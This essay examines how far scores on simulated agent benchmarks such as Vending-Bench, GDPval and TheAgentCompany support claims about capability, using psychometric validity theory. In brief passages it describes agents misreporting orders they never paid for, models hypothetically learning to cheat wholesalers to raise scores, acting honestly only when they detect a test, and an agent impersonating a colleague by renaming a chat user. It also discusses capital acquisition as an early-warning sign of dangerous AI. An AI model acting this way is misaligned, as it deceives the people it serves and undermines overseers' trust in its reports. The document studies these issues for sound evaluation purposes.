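# Simulated tasks as measures of what AI agents can do: the validity of agent benchmarks and the case of small economic simulations

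## From a benchmark score to a claim about capability

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again. People who build, buy or regulate agents want to know what an agent can do before anyone relies on it. Much of their information comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many of these tasks take place in a simulation. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent has to run a vending machine business for a simulated year.

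The pretend money has no value, so a score in such a test matters as evidence of something outside it, such as the ability to run a business or keep to a plan over thousands of steps. For about seventy years, psychologists have studied when a test score supports that kind of conclusion, a question they call validity. Most of their vocabulary, developed for tests of people, also applies to agents, though some of it fits awkwardly.

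### An agent that orders stock

Suppose a designer builds a simulated kiosk that sells canned drinks. Written instructions tell the model to run the kiosk for thirty days, starting with 500 dollars, and finish with as much money as possible. The model has tools to read and send e-mail, count the stock, set prices, pay invoices and end the day. It counts the stock, finds twelve cans of cola, and e-mails a wholesaler to ask the price of a hundred more. A second language model, which plays the wholesaler, replies that they cost 60 dollars, payable in advance. The first model pays, and a program takes 60 dollars from the account and schedules a delivery for day four. A formula determines how many cans customers buy each day. On day thirty, a short program records the account balance, 640 dollars, as the score.

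The environment is everything that responds to the agent: the wholesaler, the delivery schedule, the sales formula and the bank account. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its instructions and any memory of earlier days. A run is one complete thirty-day attempt, and its transcript records every message, tool call and result. The grader is the program that reads the balance, though in other tests a person or another language model does the grading. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses nearly the same terms but calls a run a trial.

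The guide distinguishes what an agent writes from what has happened. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the kiosk agent can note that the cola is on its way when it never paid for the order, and a grader that checked only the agent's closing report would count the order as done.

A score also reflects both the model and its harness. Anthropic engineers who built a harness for long programming jobs found that condensing the record of earlier work was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to perform well. They had to clear the record and restart the model with a handover note. Without those resets, the same model would have scored worse, and they might have blamed the model.

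Evaluators simulate kiosks because a thirty-day run in a real one takes thirty days and costs real stock. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes human interaction at the scale an evaluation needs as "expensive and slow". A program can start a hundred kiosks at once from the same opening state, and a mistake in any of them harms nobody. Medical schools simulate patients for similar reasons. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, list a safe setting, conditions that examiners can hold constant across learners, and the freedom to stage events that are rare or would put a patient at risk. They also note a drawback, which is that examiners usually want to know how well someone would perform in real life rather than in a simulation.

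### The chain of inferences

Someone who concludes from the 640 dollars that the agent could manage a shop is making three inferences. They infer success at the simulated task from the score, a general capability from that success, and performance in the real world from that capability.

The general capability is a construct, an attribute that a test is used to measure but nobody can observe directly. For long simulated tasks, the construct is often long-term coherence, which means keeping to a purpose and an accurate picture of one's situation over a very long run. The kiosk task is a proxy, a stand-in for what one wants to know about. Profit in a real kiosk would be a criterion, an outcome outside the test that one can check the scores against. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct.

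The score itself can be wrong. A bug in the program that debits the account may make some deliveries free. The instructions may leave out something that the grader checks. Anthropic mentions tasks that required the agent to write a script but didn't say where to save it, though the tests looked in one particular place. It advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model. A grader can also reject good work. Given a flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, although by Anthropic's account it served the customer better than the expected answer would have.

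Chance also affects benchmark scores, because the same model in the same environment acts differently from run to run. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of $k$ runs with probability $p^k$ and in at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three runs, these probabilities are about 42 and 98 percent. A shopkeeper who needs an order to go right every week should look at the lower one.

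When the score is an amount of money, the spread between runs matters as much as the average, but a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of that spread. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) gives the relative error of an estimated standard deviation as $1/\sqrt{2(R-1)}$ for $R$ runs, which is about 27 percent for eight runs and about 35 percent for five. The formula assumes that results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. They may not in a business simulation where some runs go bankrupt and others prosper, so the true uncertainty could well be larger.

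Even if the 640 dollars is accurate and repeatable, it may depend little on long-term coherence. An agent that orders a hundred cans every Monday, whatever has happened since the last order, needs almost no memory, but it will do well if the sales formula penalizes mistakes only lightly. The model that plays the wholesaler may also give a discount to any agent that writes politely. Psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, call such influences construct-irrelevant variance. They use the term construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out important parts of what it claims to cover, as the kiosk would if no delivery ever came late and no plan ever needed changing. Auditors of agent benchmarks use a related term, protocol validity, for the condition that a high score requires the intended capability, given everything the agent can see and do.

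Reliability does not solve these problems. If politeness earns the discount, twenty runs may agree almost to the dollar and still all measure politeness. Caban makes the same point about panels of raters who score an agent's dealings with simulated users. Their agreement may only show that they all looked at the same distorted material.

The last inference, to performance in the world, can fail even when the agent has the capability. Roig quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who said of language models that pass professional exams that a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions all day. An agent running a real shop would also have to deal with thieves, a landlord, and wholesalers who telephone, ship the wrong goods and change their terms. A simulation can also understate how well an agent would do, since a real wholesaler might sort out a muddled order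 that a simulated one would reject.

Caban proposes that the validity of an agent evaluation can be no greater than the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulation and its grading, so moderate faults in all three can combine into a serious one. He offers the formula as a heuristic and has not proved it. It treats validity as a measurable fraction at each stage, but he finds that nobody has yet measured it for grading on the benchmarks he examined. Even without the formula, a fault at one stage limits the whole evaluation, because excellent grading cannot repair a task that measures the wrong thing.

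### From validating a test to validating an interpretation

The term construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Testers could already correlate scores with a criterion. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. Testers could also define a universe of tasks and draw a fair sample from it. Neither method is enough for a quality like anxiety, because no single outcome defines it and nobody can list every anxious act. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that construct validation is necessary whenever no criterion and no universe of content is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured.

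Cronbach and Meehl illustrated construct validation with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might measure academic ambition instead, since an ambitious student would sweat too. The investigator therefore gathers more evidence. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Confidence that X measures proneness to anxiety grows as the findings fit what the theory of anxiety predicts and fail to fit rival explanations.

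Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observable events. At least some of the laws must involve things one can observe, and when there are few laws, the construct's meaning stays vague. This fairly describes long-term coherence in agents, which has an intuitive meaning but few established laws. Cronbach and Meehl also held that after repeated negative results, a person who claims that a test reflects a construct cannot maintain the claim. They criticized test makers who offer excuses in place of evidence, writing that "rationalization is not construct validation".

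They warn that an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect, even though scores should rise with age. A language model's release date may have the same effect as age, since newer models outperform older ones on a great many tests. Two agent benchmarks can then correlate strongly across models even if they have little in common beyond the general improvement of models over time.

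They also discussed coaching, using a distinction they credit to the psychologist Gulliksen. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and the pupil's schoolwork, the higher score does not count against the test. If it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on simulated shops, the check is whether the model also gets better at running shops it has not trained on.

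By 1989 validity had split into several types, and testers could pick whichever type their test satisfied. That year Samuel Messick proposed a unified framework, which treated validity as a single judgement about whether the evidence as a whole supports what people conclude from a score. The old types became sources of evidence for that judgement. Cook and Hatala criticise the framework because it gives no guidance on which evidence to seek first.

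Michael Kane's argument-based approach deals with that. The investigator first writes down the intended interpretation and use of the score, with every assumption they need, then tests the most doubtful assumptions and judges whether the argument holds. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, sets out four inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a score, generalisation treats the score as a reflection of performance in the test setting, extrapolation treats it as a reflection of performance in the real world, and implications lead to a decision. The kiosk chain is nearly the same, but it treats general capability as a separate stage because claims about agents often stop there.

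In Kane's approach, researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the test itself. Cook and Hatala show why with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. It remains useful for following the disease after treatment. Similarly, a kiosk score might support the claim that one model keeps better track of deliveries than another in the same harness, without supporting the claim that either can be left alone to run a shop.

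Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this broad notion of validity combines two incompatible concerns, how well the evidence supports a meaning for the score and how well it supports a use. The objection applies to benchmarks because a score could mean exactly what its designers say and still be a bad reason to deploy an agent, for instance if the agent's rare mistakes are disastrous.

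### Five kinds of evidence

Three American professional associations have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, according to *Testing Standards*, a page by one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 1999 and 2014 editions adopt Messick's sources of evidence, each of which has a plain equivalent in the kiosk.

| Kind of evidence | What the investigator asks | Example for the kiosk agent |
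|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks represent the construct? | Shopkeepers list the decisions they face in a month and check how many of them the simulation contains. |
| Response processes | Does the agent reach its score in the way the interpretation assumes? | A reader of the transcripts checks whether the agent reordered because stock was low or out of a fixed habit. |
| Internal structure | Do the parts of the test hang together as the construct implies? | If coherence is one capability, agents that keep accurate stock records should also keep track of unpaid invoices. |
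| Relations to other variables | Do scores go with the outcomes they should go with, and not with others? | Agents with high balances also make more profit in real kiosks, and the balance tracks their skill at short sums only weakly. |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the score? | Developers train models to raise the balance, and the models learn to cheat wholesalers. |

A harmful consequence counts against the interpretation only if it results from a fault in the measurement. The consequence in the last row does, because a balance that rises with cheating is a poor measure of good management.

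One of these kinds of evidence, how a test-taker arrives at an answer, is unusually easy to collect from agents. With people, investigators have to ask them to think aloud or watch them work. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching, because a low score on a mathematics test means something different if students keep misreading the questions. An agent's transcript already records every tool call, although the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its action. Evidence about real kiosks costs far more to collect, because somebody has to run them.

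### Capability and propensity

So far the construct has been a capability, something an agent can do. A test may instead measure a propensity, something an agent tends to do when it could act otherwise. For the kiosk agent, a capability test could check whether it can write a wholesaler a convincing lie about a rival's prices, and a propensity test could count how often it does so when nobody has asked it to. Benchmark designers do not always separate the two, and Anthropic's definition of an evaluation suite covers tasks that measure "capabilities or behaviors".

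Capabilities and propensities need different tests. A clear success that isn't due to luck shows that an agent has a capability, at least in that harness, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. A designer who wants to find the limit of what an agent can do therefore has reason to give it every help. The same help would distort a measurement of propensity, which should use instructions like those of ordinary use and record how often the agent shows the behavior over many runs and situations.

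Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which testers changed the directions from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". If such a passing influence swings the scores widely, they argued, a score can reflect a person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. The kiosk's instruction to finish with as much money as possible is closer to the employer version. An agent that lies to the wholesaler has shown that it lies under that instruction, but it might stop if the instructions also mentioned honesty. An agent might also recognise the kiosk as a test and never lie there, yet lie in a real shop. The final balance also mixes the two constructs, since an agent that passes up a chance to cheat the wholesaler will finish with less money than an equally capable agent that cheats.

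## The arguments for using a simulated task

Designers of agent benchmarks usually give their reasons for using a simulated task in a sentence or two of a paper's introduction. Some say that a long run of simple tasks isolates one capability. Others say they drew their tasks from real work or copied the conditions in which people do it. Some argue that an agent that fails an easy version of a job would also fail the real one. Designers worried about dangerous AI also want early warning of the abilities it would need. These arguments support different conclusions from a score, so they need different evidence.

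Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers justify their tests. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model left 522 papers, and 29 experts narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent of the 445 papers made some case for construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

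Even the 53.4 percent is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and Vending-Bench appeared after the period it covers.

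### Simple steps in a long run

The isolation argument comes from *Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025), the two founders of Andon Labs. They started from a speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that language models had not become digital co-workers because they lacked long-term coherence. METR, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had already found that models gain far less than people do from extra time. But METR's tasks were difficult pieces of AI research, and a model can fail those because it doesn't know enough. Backlund and Petersson therefore chose a very long job in which every step is easy, such as ordering drinks or setting a price. If a model can do every step and still fails the job, the length of the run should be the cause.

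This reasoning has a gap, because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a model takes each step correctly with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent. The probability that it completes 2,000 steps without an error is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 13.5 percent. If a single error were fatal, this model would fail most runs of that length without losing track of its purpose.

Evidence for a separate capability has to come from how a model behaves after an error. A shopkeeper who forgets an order can notice the empty shelf and order again. Backlund and Petersson report that models rarely recovered from what they call "meltdown" loops. They also found no clear link between these failures and the point at which the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up. Both findings fit a loss of coherence better than a steady accumulation of slips.

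Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the sub-tasks separately, which is a more direct check. An evaluator could copy the stock list and unread mail from day 200 of a run, give them to the same model without the run's earlier history, and see whether it places a sensible order. If it does, but did not during the original run, the length of the run is a likely cause of the failure.

Even then, the final balance would reflect more than coherence. Backlund and Petersson present the benchmark as a test of both long-term coherence and the ability to acquire capital, and a single sum of money cannot measure the two separately.

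A capability can have its own name without being distinct from other capabilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 benchmarks of safety. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. One measure of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

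Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model answers in one turn, so their results don't show how agent benchmarks would fare. The same method would suit agent benchmarks. If Vending-Bench measures long-term coherence, its ranking of models should be closer to the rankings from other very long tasks than to those from short programming problems.

### Tasks drawn from real work

A benchmark designer can sample the work itself instead of naming a capability to measure. If the tasks are a fair sample of what accountants do, the share that a model completes estimates the share of all accountants' tasks it can complete. The full set of accountants' tasks is the universe of content that Cronbach and Meehl described, and sampling from it requires no theory of what makes a good accountant.

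OpenAI's benchmark GDPval relies on this argument. The model receives a request with any files it needs and hands back a finished piece of work, without a simulated environment. To choose the tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within these sectors, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of the work was digital. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews.

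Experts chose the tasks carefully, but not at random. They rated the tasks highly for representativeness, but a collection of typical tasks can still omit a whole kind of work. Patwardhan and colleagues compared their 220 published tasks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and what people do in them. The published tasks covered 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in the comparison, or about 14 percent.

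They also left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Each prompt also supplies the full context, which an employee often has to find out. To test the effect of this, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length on average, removing help such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. At least for that model, the sample omitted a harder part of the job than it kept, so the score overstates how much of the whole job the model can do.

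Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company with 175 tasks, in which an agent writes code, fills in spreadsheets and messages coworkers. They criticised earlier designers for choosing tasks from the daily lives of computer science researchers. To choose their own, they used O*NET and wage statistics to find occupations with many workers and high pay, then excluded those that need much physical labour, such as nursing. They chose a software company because it could include tasks from several of the remaining occupations.

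Xu and colleagues used the labour statistics to choose the setting, but they chose the tasks themselves by consulting the O*NET lists, drawing on their own experience and brainstorming with language models. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this method, the tasks may differ somewhat from those people do in real companies. They also warn readers not to infer from the benchmark that any particular job is at risk, because it never covers all the tasks in an occupation.

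Most designers sample less carefully than this. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 17.1 percent of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3 percent took all their items from data that was easy to obtain. The review illustrates the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

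Convenience also affects which kinds of work have benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the American labour market, using O*NET's 1,016 occupations. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks. GPT-5 matched each task's instructions to areas of work and to skills, and its agreement with two human annotators was about 90 percent in a check of 90 tasks.

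The tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples, although the researchers estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital. Legal work accounted for 0.3 percent, although it is 70 percent digital. The benchmarks concentrated on skills in getting information and working with computers, and largely neglected dealing with other people, which most jobs require. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers favour work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

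These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled. They stopped taking tasks from a benchmark once new ones added little variety, so a benchmark with 16,833 tasks contributed 300, the same as one that had only 300. A match also shows only that a task is relevant to an occupation and does not show that it is as complicated as the real work, as Wang and colleagues note. Vending-Bench is not among the 43. Running a shop is largely management, so simulated businesses address one of the gaps, though a single business is hardly a representative sample of management work.

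### Copying the conditions of work

Designers also defend a simulation by pointing out that it resembles a workplace. In TheAgentCompany, the agent uses working copies of office software, including GitLab for code and RocketChat for messages. Language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on TheAgentCompany's environment because it "approximates real-world applications more closely than other benchmarks".

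That only compares the simulation with other benchmarks, and even the benchmark closest to real work may differ greatly from it. The simulation's value as a test depends on whether it reproduces the features that make the work difficult. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do digital work, suggest two such features, persistence and openness. Persistence is how long a responsibility stays open. A translator may finish on delivering a text, while a shop manager has to deal with whatever happens next. Openness is how much of the relevant information and rules an agent must discover as it works. TheAgentCompany has some openness, because agents must sometimes ask colleagues for facts, but its designers mostly chose tasks with well-defined goals and clear criteria for success. Vending-Bench has more persistence, since an order placed one week affects what the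 agent can sell the next.

Making a task resemble real work can also make it harder to isolate the skill being tested. One program in TheAgentCompany greets users with a welcome window, and an agent that read web pages as text kept getting stuck because it couldn't click the button to close the window. Real office software has such windows, so the obstacle is realistic. But an agent that fails a finance task for this reason may still understand finance well. Removing the window would make the task a better test of finance, though less like real office work.

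In other places, the simulated office allows actions that colleagues in a real one would probably object to. One agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it gave another user that person's name.

Designers can test how much such differences matter by running the same agents in a more realistic setting. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31.2 percent of papers included this kind of comparison. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

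### What follows from a failure

Many simulations are plainly easier than the job they imitate, so an agent that fails the simulation will surely fail at the job, though success in the simulation doesn't show that the agent can do the job. Xu and colleagues reason much like this about TheAgentCompany. Agents failed most tasks "even in a relatively simplified benchmarking setting", and the researchers took this as a sign that agents were far from doing most human jobs on their own. Their results are from 2024 and 2025, and the conclusion applies only to the agents of that time.

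If a simulated shop demands nothing that a real shop doesn't, any agent that can run the real shop can also run the simulated one. It follows that an agent that cannot run the simulated shop cannot run the real one. Actual simulations don't fit this condition so neatly, so the inference is better stated in terms of probability.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents could run a real shop, and that 90 percent of those 100 pass the simulation, along with 50 percent of the other 900.

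| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could run a real shop | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Could not | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Before the test, any one agent has a 10 percent chance of being able to run a real shop. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{90}{540} \approx 17\%.$$

After a failure, the probability that the agent is able is $10/460$, or about 2 percent. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent is able by 1.8, while a failure divides them by 5, so a failure is much stronger evidence. This is a weaker, more realistic form of the one-way argument.

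The asymmetry disappears if the simulation is harder than reality in some respect. Suppose the simulated wholesaler rejects any order with a misspelt product name, where a real one would telephone to ask what the customer meant. If this lowers the pass rates to 40 percent for capable agents and 20 percent for the others, then 40 capable agents and 180 others pass. A pass still raises the probability that an agent is capable from 10 percent to about 18 percent. But 60 of the 780 agents that fail are capable, so a fail lowers the probability only to about 8 percent. A simulation can be easier than the real job in most ways and still make failure nearly uninformative, if one added difficulty stops enough capable agents.

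Such difficulties do occur. In one Vending-Bench run, a model that could not stock its machine searched for a support team to contact, but the simulation had none. The harness can also be an obstacle. GPT-4o completed 8.6 percent of the tasks in TheAgentCompany in one harness and 4.0 percent in another, so the second harness probably caused some of its failures. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so one failure may show only that success is unlikely, while the argument holds only if the agent cannot succeed.

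### Capability, success and the grader's verdict

For a pass and a fail both to be conclusive, a benchmark would have to meet two conditions, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict is positive if and only if the agent has solved the task. Together they amount to

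$$\text{capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive verdict}.$$

Each double arrow can fail in either direction. The kiosk agent that orders a hundred cans every Monday violates the first, because it succeeds at the task without having the capability. A grader that accepts an agent's closing report without checking it violates the second, because it can pass an agent that failed the task.

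Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why these conditions are particularly hard for agent benchmarks to meet. An agent works in an environment with tools, and a fault in either can create a shortcut or make a task impossible. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one section, so agents could fail them for reasons unrelated to their ability. The results are also harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, because an agent returns text, code or a changed database, and nobody can list every acceptable version in advance. τ-bench, which tests customer service, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the booking is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

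More careful engineering can fix many of these faults, but it can't achieve strict equivalence for most interesting capabilities. Long-term coherence comes in degrees, and an agent with a fair amount of it will succeed in some runs and fail in others. Different abilities can also substitute for one another. One agent may keep track of deliveries by writing good notes, while another may check the stock so often that it hardly needs to keep track. When the score is a sum of money, someone also has to decide how much counts as success, since there is no obvious threshold.

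Zhu and colleagues accept that designers cannot always avoid such problems, and ask them to report how much the remaining faults affect the results. In the shop example, strict equivalence would mean that all capable agents pass and no others do. A designer who cannot achieve that could still try to estimate, and report, what percentage of each group passes. Even a benchmark that met both conditions perfectly would not settle the last inference, from the capability to performance in a real shop.

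### Early warning

Backlund and Petersson's other reason for simulating a business is safety. An agent that runs a business has to acquire capital and manage resources, and they point out that many hypothetical scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require these abilities. They warn that without reliable evaluations, "we risk being unprepared when the capabilities emerge".

Which errors matter most depends on whether a test is used for hiring or as an alarm. In the table above, a shop owner hiring an agent would worry about the 450 that passed but could not do the job. Someone watching for dangerous abilities would worry about the 10 that could do it but failed, because the test gave no warning about them. False alarms matter less, as long as they are not so frequent that people stop responding.

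The alarm depends on the claim that the dangerous scenarios require capital. A model that cannot acquire capital cannot carry out a scenario that requires it. But a model that fails to make money from a vending machine might still acquire capital by fraud, theft or persuading a wealthy supporter. Success is also weak evidence of danger, since selling drinks to simulated customers is very different from gathering resources while people try to stop it. The argument is more convincing for a trend than for a single score. If successive models earn steadily more with less help, evaluators have a reason to test the ability to acquire capital more directly. They would also need to decide in advance which results call for which precautions.

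Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that using the benchmark for early warning carries a risk, since developers who train their models to do well on it may strengthen the ability it was meant to monitor. They judge that the benefit of timely safety measures outweighs this risk, but give no estimate of either.

Patwardhan and colleagues make an economic version of the argument for GDPval. They write that statistics on AI adoption and growth are informative but late, because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Tests of what models can do could indicate economic effects before they occur. This works only if scores predict the later effects, and only a comparison with what happens in workplaces can establish that they do.

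### Is a narrow proxy better than none?

The broadest objection to these arguments predates most agent benchmarks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general intelligence. They argued that no fixed set of tasks could support this interpretation, and called this a problem of construct validity. In a passage that Roig quotes, they called the framing of a benchmark as general-purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive". They argued that this framing misdirects the design of tasks, and that by misrepresenting performance it can lead people to misuse models.

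Their criticism is of general claims, so it does not apply to a narrow test used to support a narrow claim. One example is GSM8K, a set of grade school mathematics problems that its makers recommended for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but see less support for reading the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Vending-Bench results could be overinterpreted in a similar way, because its subtitle describes it as a benchmark for the long-term coherence of autonomous agents, but its evidence comes from one kind of business.

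Designers do not usually answer Raji and colleagues directly, but their papers suggest that an imperfect measure is better than none. Backlund and Petersson make a version of this argument when they warn about being unprepared. In their paper on TheAgentCompany, Xu and colleagues note that some people expect AI to automate most human labour within a couple of years, while others doubt that language models can reason at all. They attribute the disagreement partly to a lack of objective benchmarks and present their own as a first step.

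Decision theory partly supports the reply. Free information cannot make a person's decisions worse on average if the person interprets it correctly, since they could ignore it. Misinterpreted information can make them worse. Suppose a company will use an agent to run a shop only if the agent is more likely than not to be capable. With no test, each of the 1,000 agents has a 10 percent chance of being capable, and the company uses none of them. If it reads the test correctly, it concludes that each agent that passes has a 17 percent chance, and it still uses none. But suppose it hears that 90 percent of capable agents pass the simulation, and takes this to mean that 90 percent of the agents that pass are capable. It then uses all 540 that pass, 450 of which cannot run a shop, and does worse than it would have with no test.

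The company could have avoided the mistake if it had known how many incapable agents also pass. A designer can estimate this only by testing agents, including some that seem likely to fail, in both real and simulated shops.

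## Simulated businesses as tests of people

To find out how well a simulation separates capable agents from incapable ones, an evaluator needs many test-takers and a record of how each one does outside the simulation. Psychologists have collected both for people. Since the early 1980s they have asked students, office workers and police officers to run simulated businesses, and in a few studies they have compared the scores with supervisors' ratings of the participants' work.

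### A shirt factory and a town

In the Tailorshop, one of the most widely used of these simulations, the participant manages a small company that makes and sells shirts. Each turn is a month. The participant sets the price of a shirt, hires workers, buys machines and material and decides how much to spend on advertising, and the program then calculates the month's results. The simulation has 24 variables, of which the participant can see 21 and set 12. The participant can influence others, such as demand, only indirectly. One month's values affect the next month's, but nobody tells the participant how. The participant usually does a six-month practice run, then tries to raise the company's value in a twelve-month run.

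In *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) gave the Tailorshop to 158 employees of companies around Heidelberg and scored the results in two ways: the total change in the simulated company's value over the year, and the number of months, from the second to the twelfth, in which the value rose. The two scores correlated at only 0.13. The number of months with a rise correlated at 0.31 with performance in a simulated space flight, while the total change correlated at 0.03. A few extreme results caused much of this difference, because the correlation for total change rose to 0.24 when the researchers trimmed the values of seven participants. A few extreme results can distort an agent benchmark in the same way if it reports only a final balance.

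The task was difficult, and men raised the company's value in an average of 3.6 of the eleven months and women in 2.25. The two groups did not differ significantly on the space flight or on an intelligence test. Earlier researchers who found a similar gap suggested that women may take fewer risks in the Tailorshop and so learn less about how it works. If so, the score partly reflects willingness to take risks.

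The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues built a much larger simulation of a small town called Lohhausen. Each participant acted as mayor for ten simulated years, giving instructions to an experimenter who entered them into the computer. The model had about 2,000 variables, and participants had to ask for most of the information they wanted. Their task was to look after the town's well-being. Well-being has no single measure, so the researchers judged each mayor by combining several indicators.

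### The dispute over intelligence

Dörner thought intelligence tests missed something important because their problems are small, clearly stated and unchanging, while a manager or a mayor has to deal with many connected things that change on their own. In the early studies, scores on the simulations barely correlated with intelligence. Dörner and others concluded that the simulations measured a separate ability, which Dörner called operative intelligence.

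A near-zero correlation with intelligence would be expected if the simulations measured a separate ability, but also if their scores were mostly noise. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, point out that the pioneers had not shown that their simulations agreed with one another or predicted success outside the laboratory. The early results were also inconsistent, with correlations with intelligence ranging from −0.52 to 0.46 in a 1991 overview by Kluwe, Misiak and Haider.

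Critics offered several explanations for the low correlations. One is that a single run of a simulation is like a test with one question, so its score is unreliable. Another is that the goals are vague. A participant playing a mayor may spend the town's savings on housing, as she intended, and still get a low score from a researcher who counts savings. Even the Tailorshop can have several goals. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, a review of the field, lists assets, profitability and reputation among them, although Danner and colleagues told their participants simply to maximize the company's value.

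Hidden connections between the variables also complicate the comparison with intelligence. A participant who can't see how advertising affects sales has to experiment or rely on prior knowledge of business. Süß and Kretzschmar analysed the results of 137 Berlin students who ran the Tailorshop twice, and found that reasoning and prior knowledge affected performance mainly indirectly. Two equally intelligent people can therefore get different results if one knows more about how companies work.

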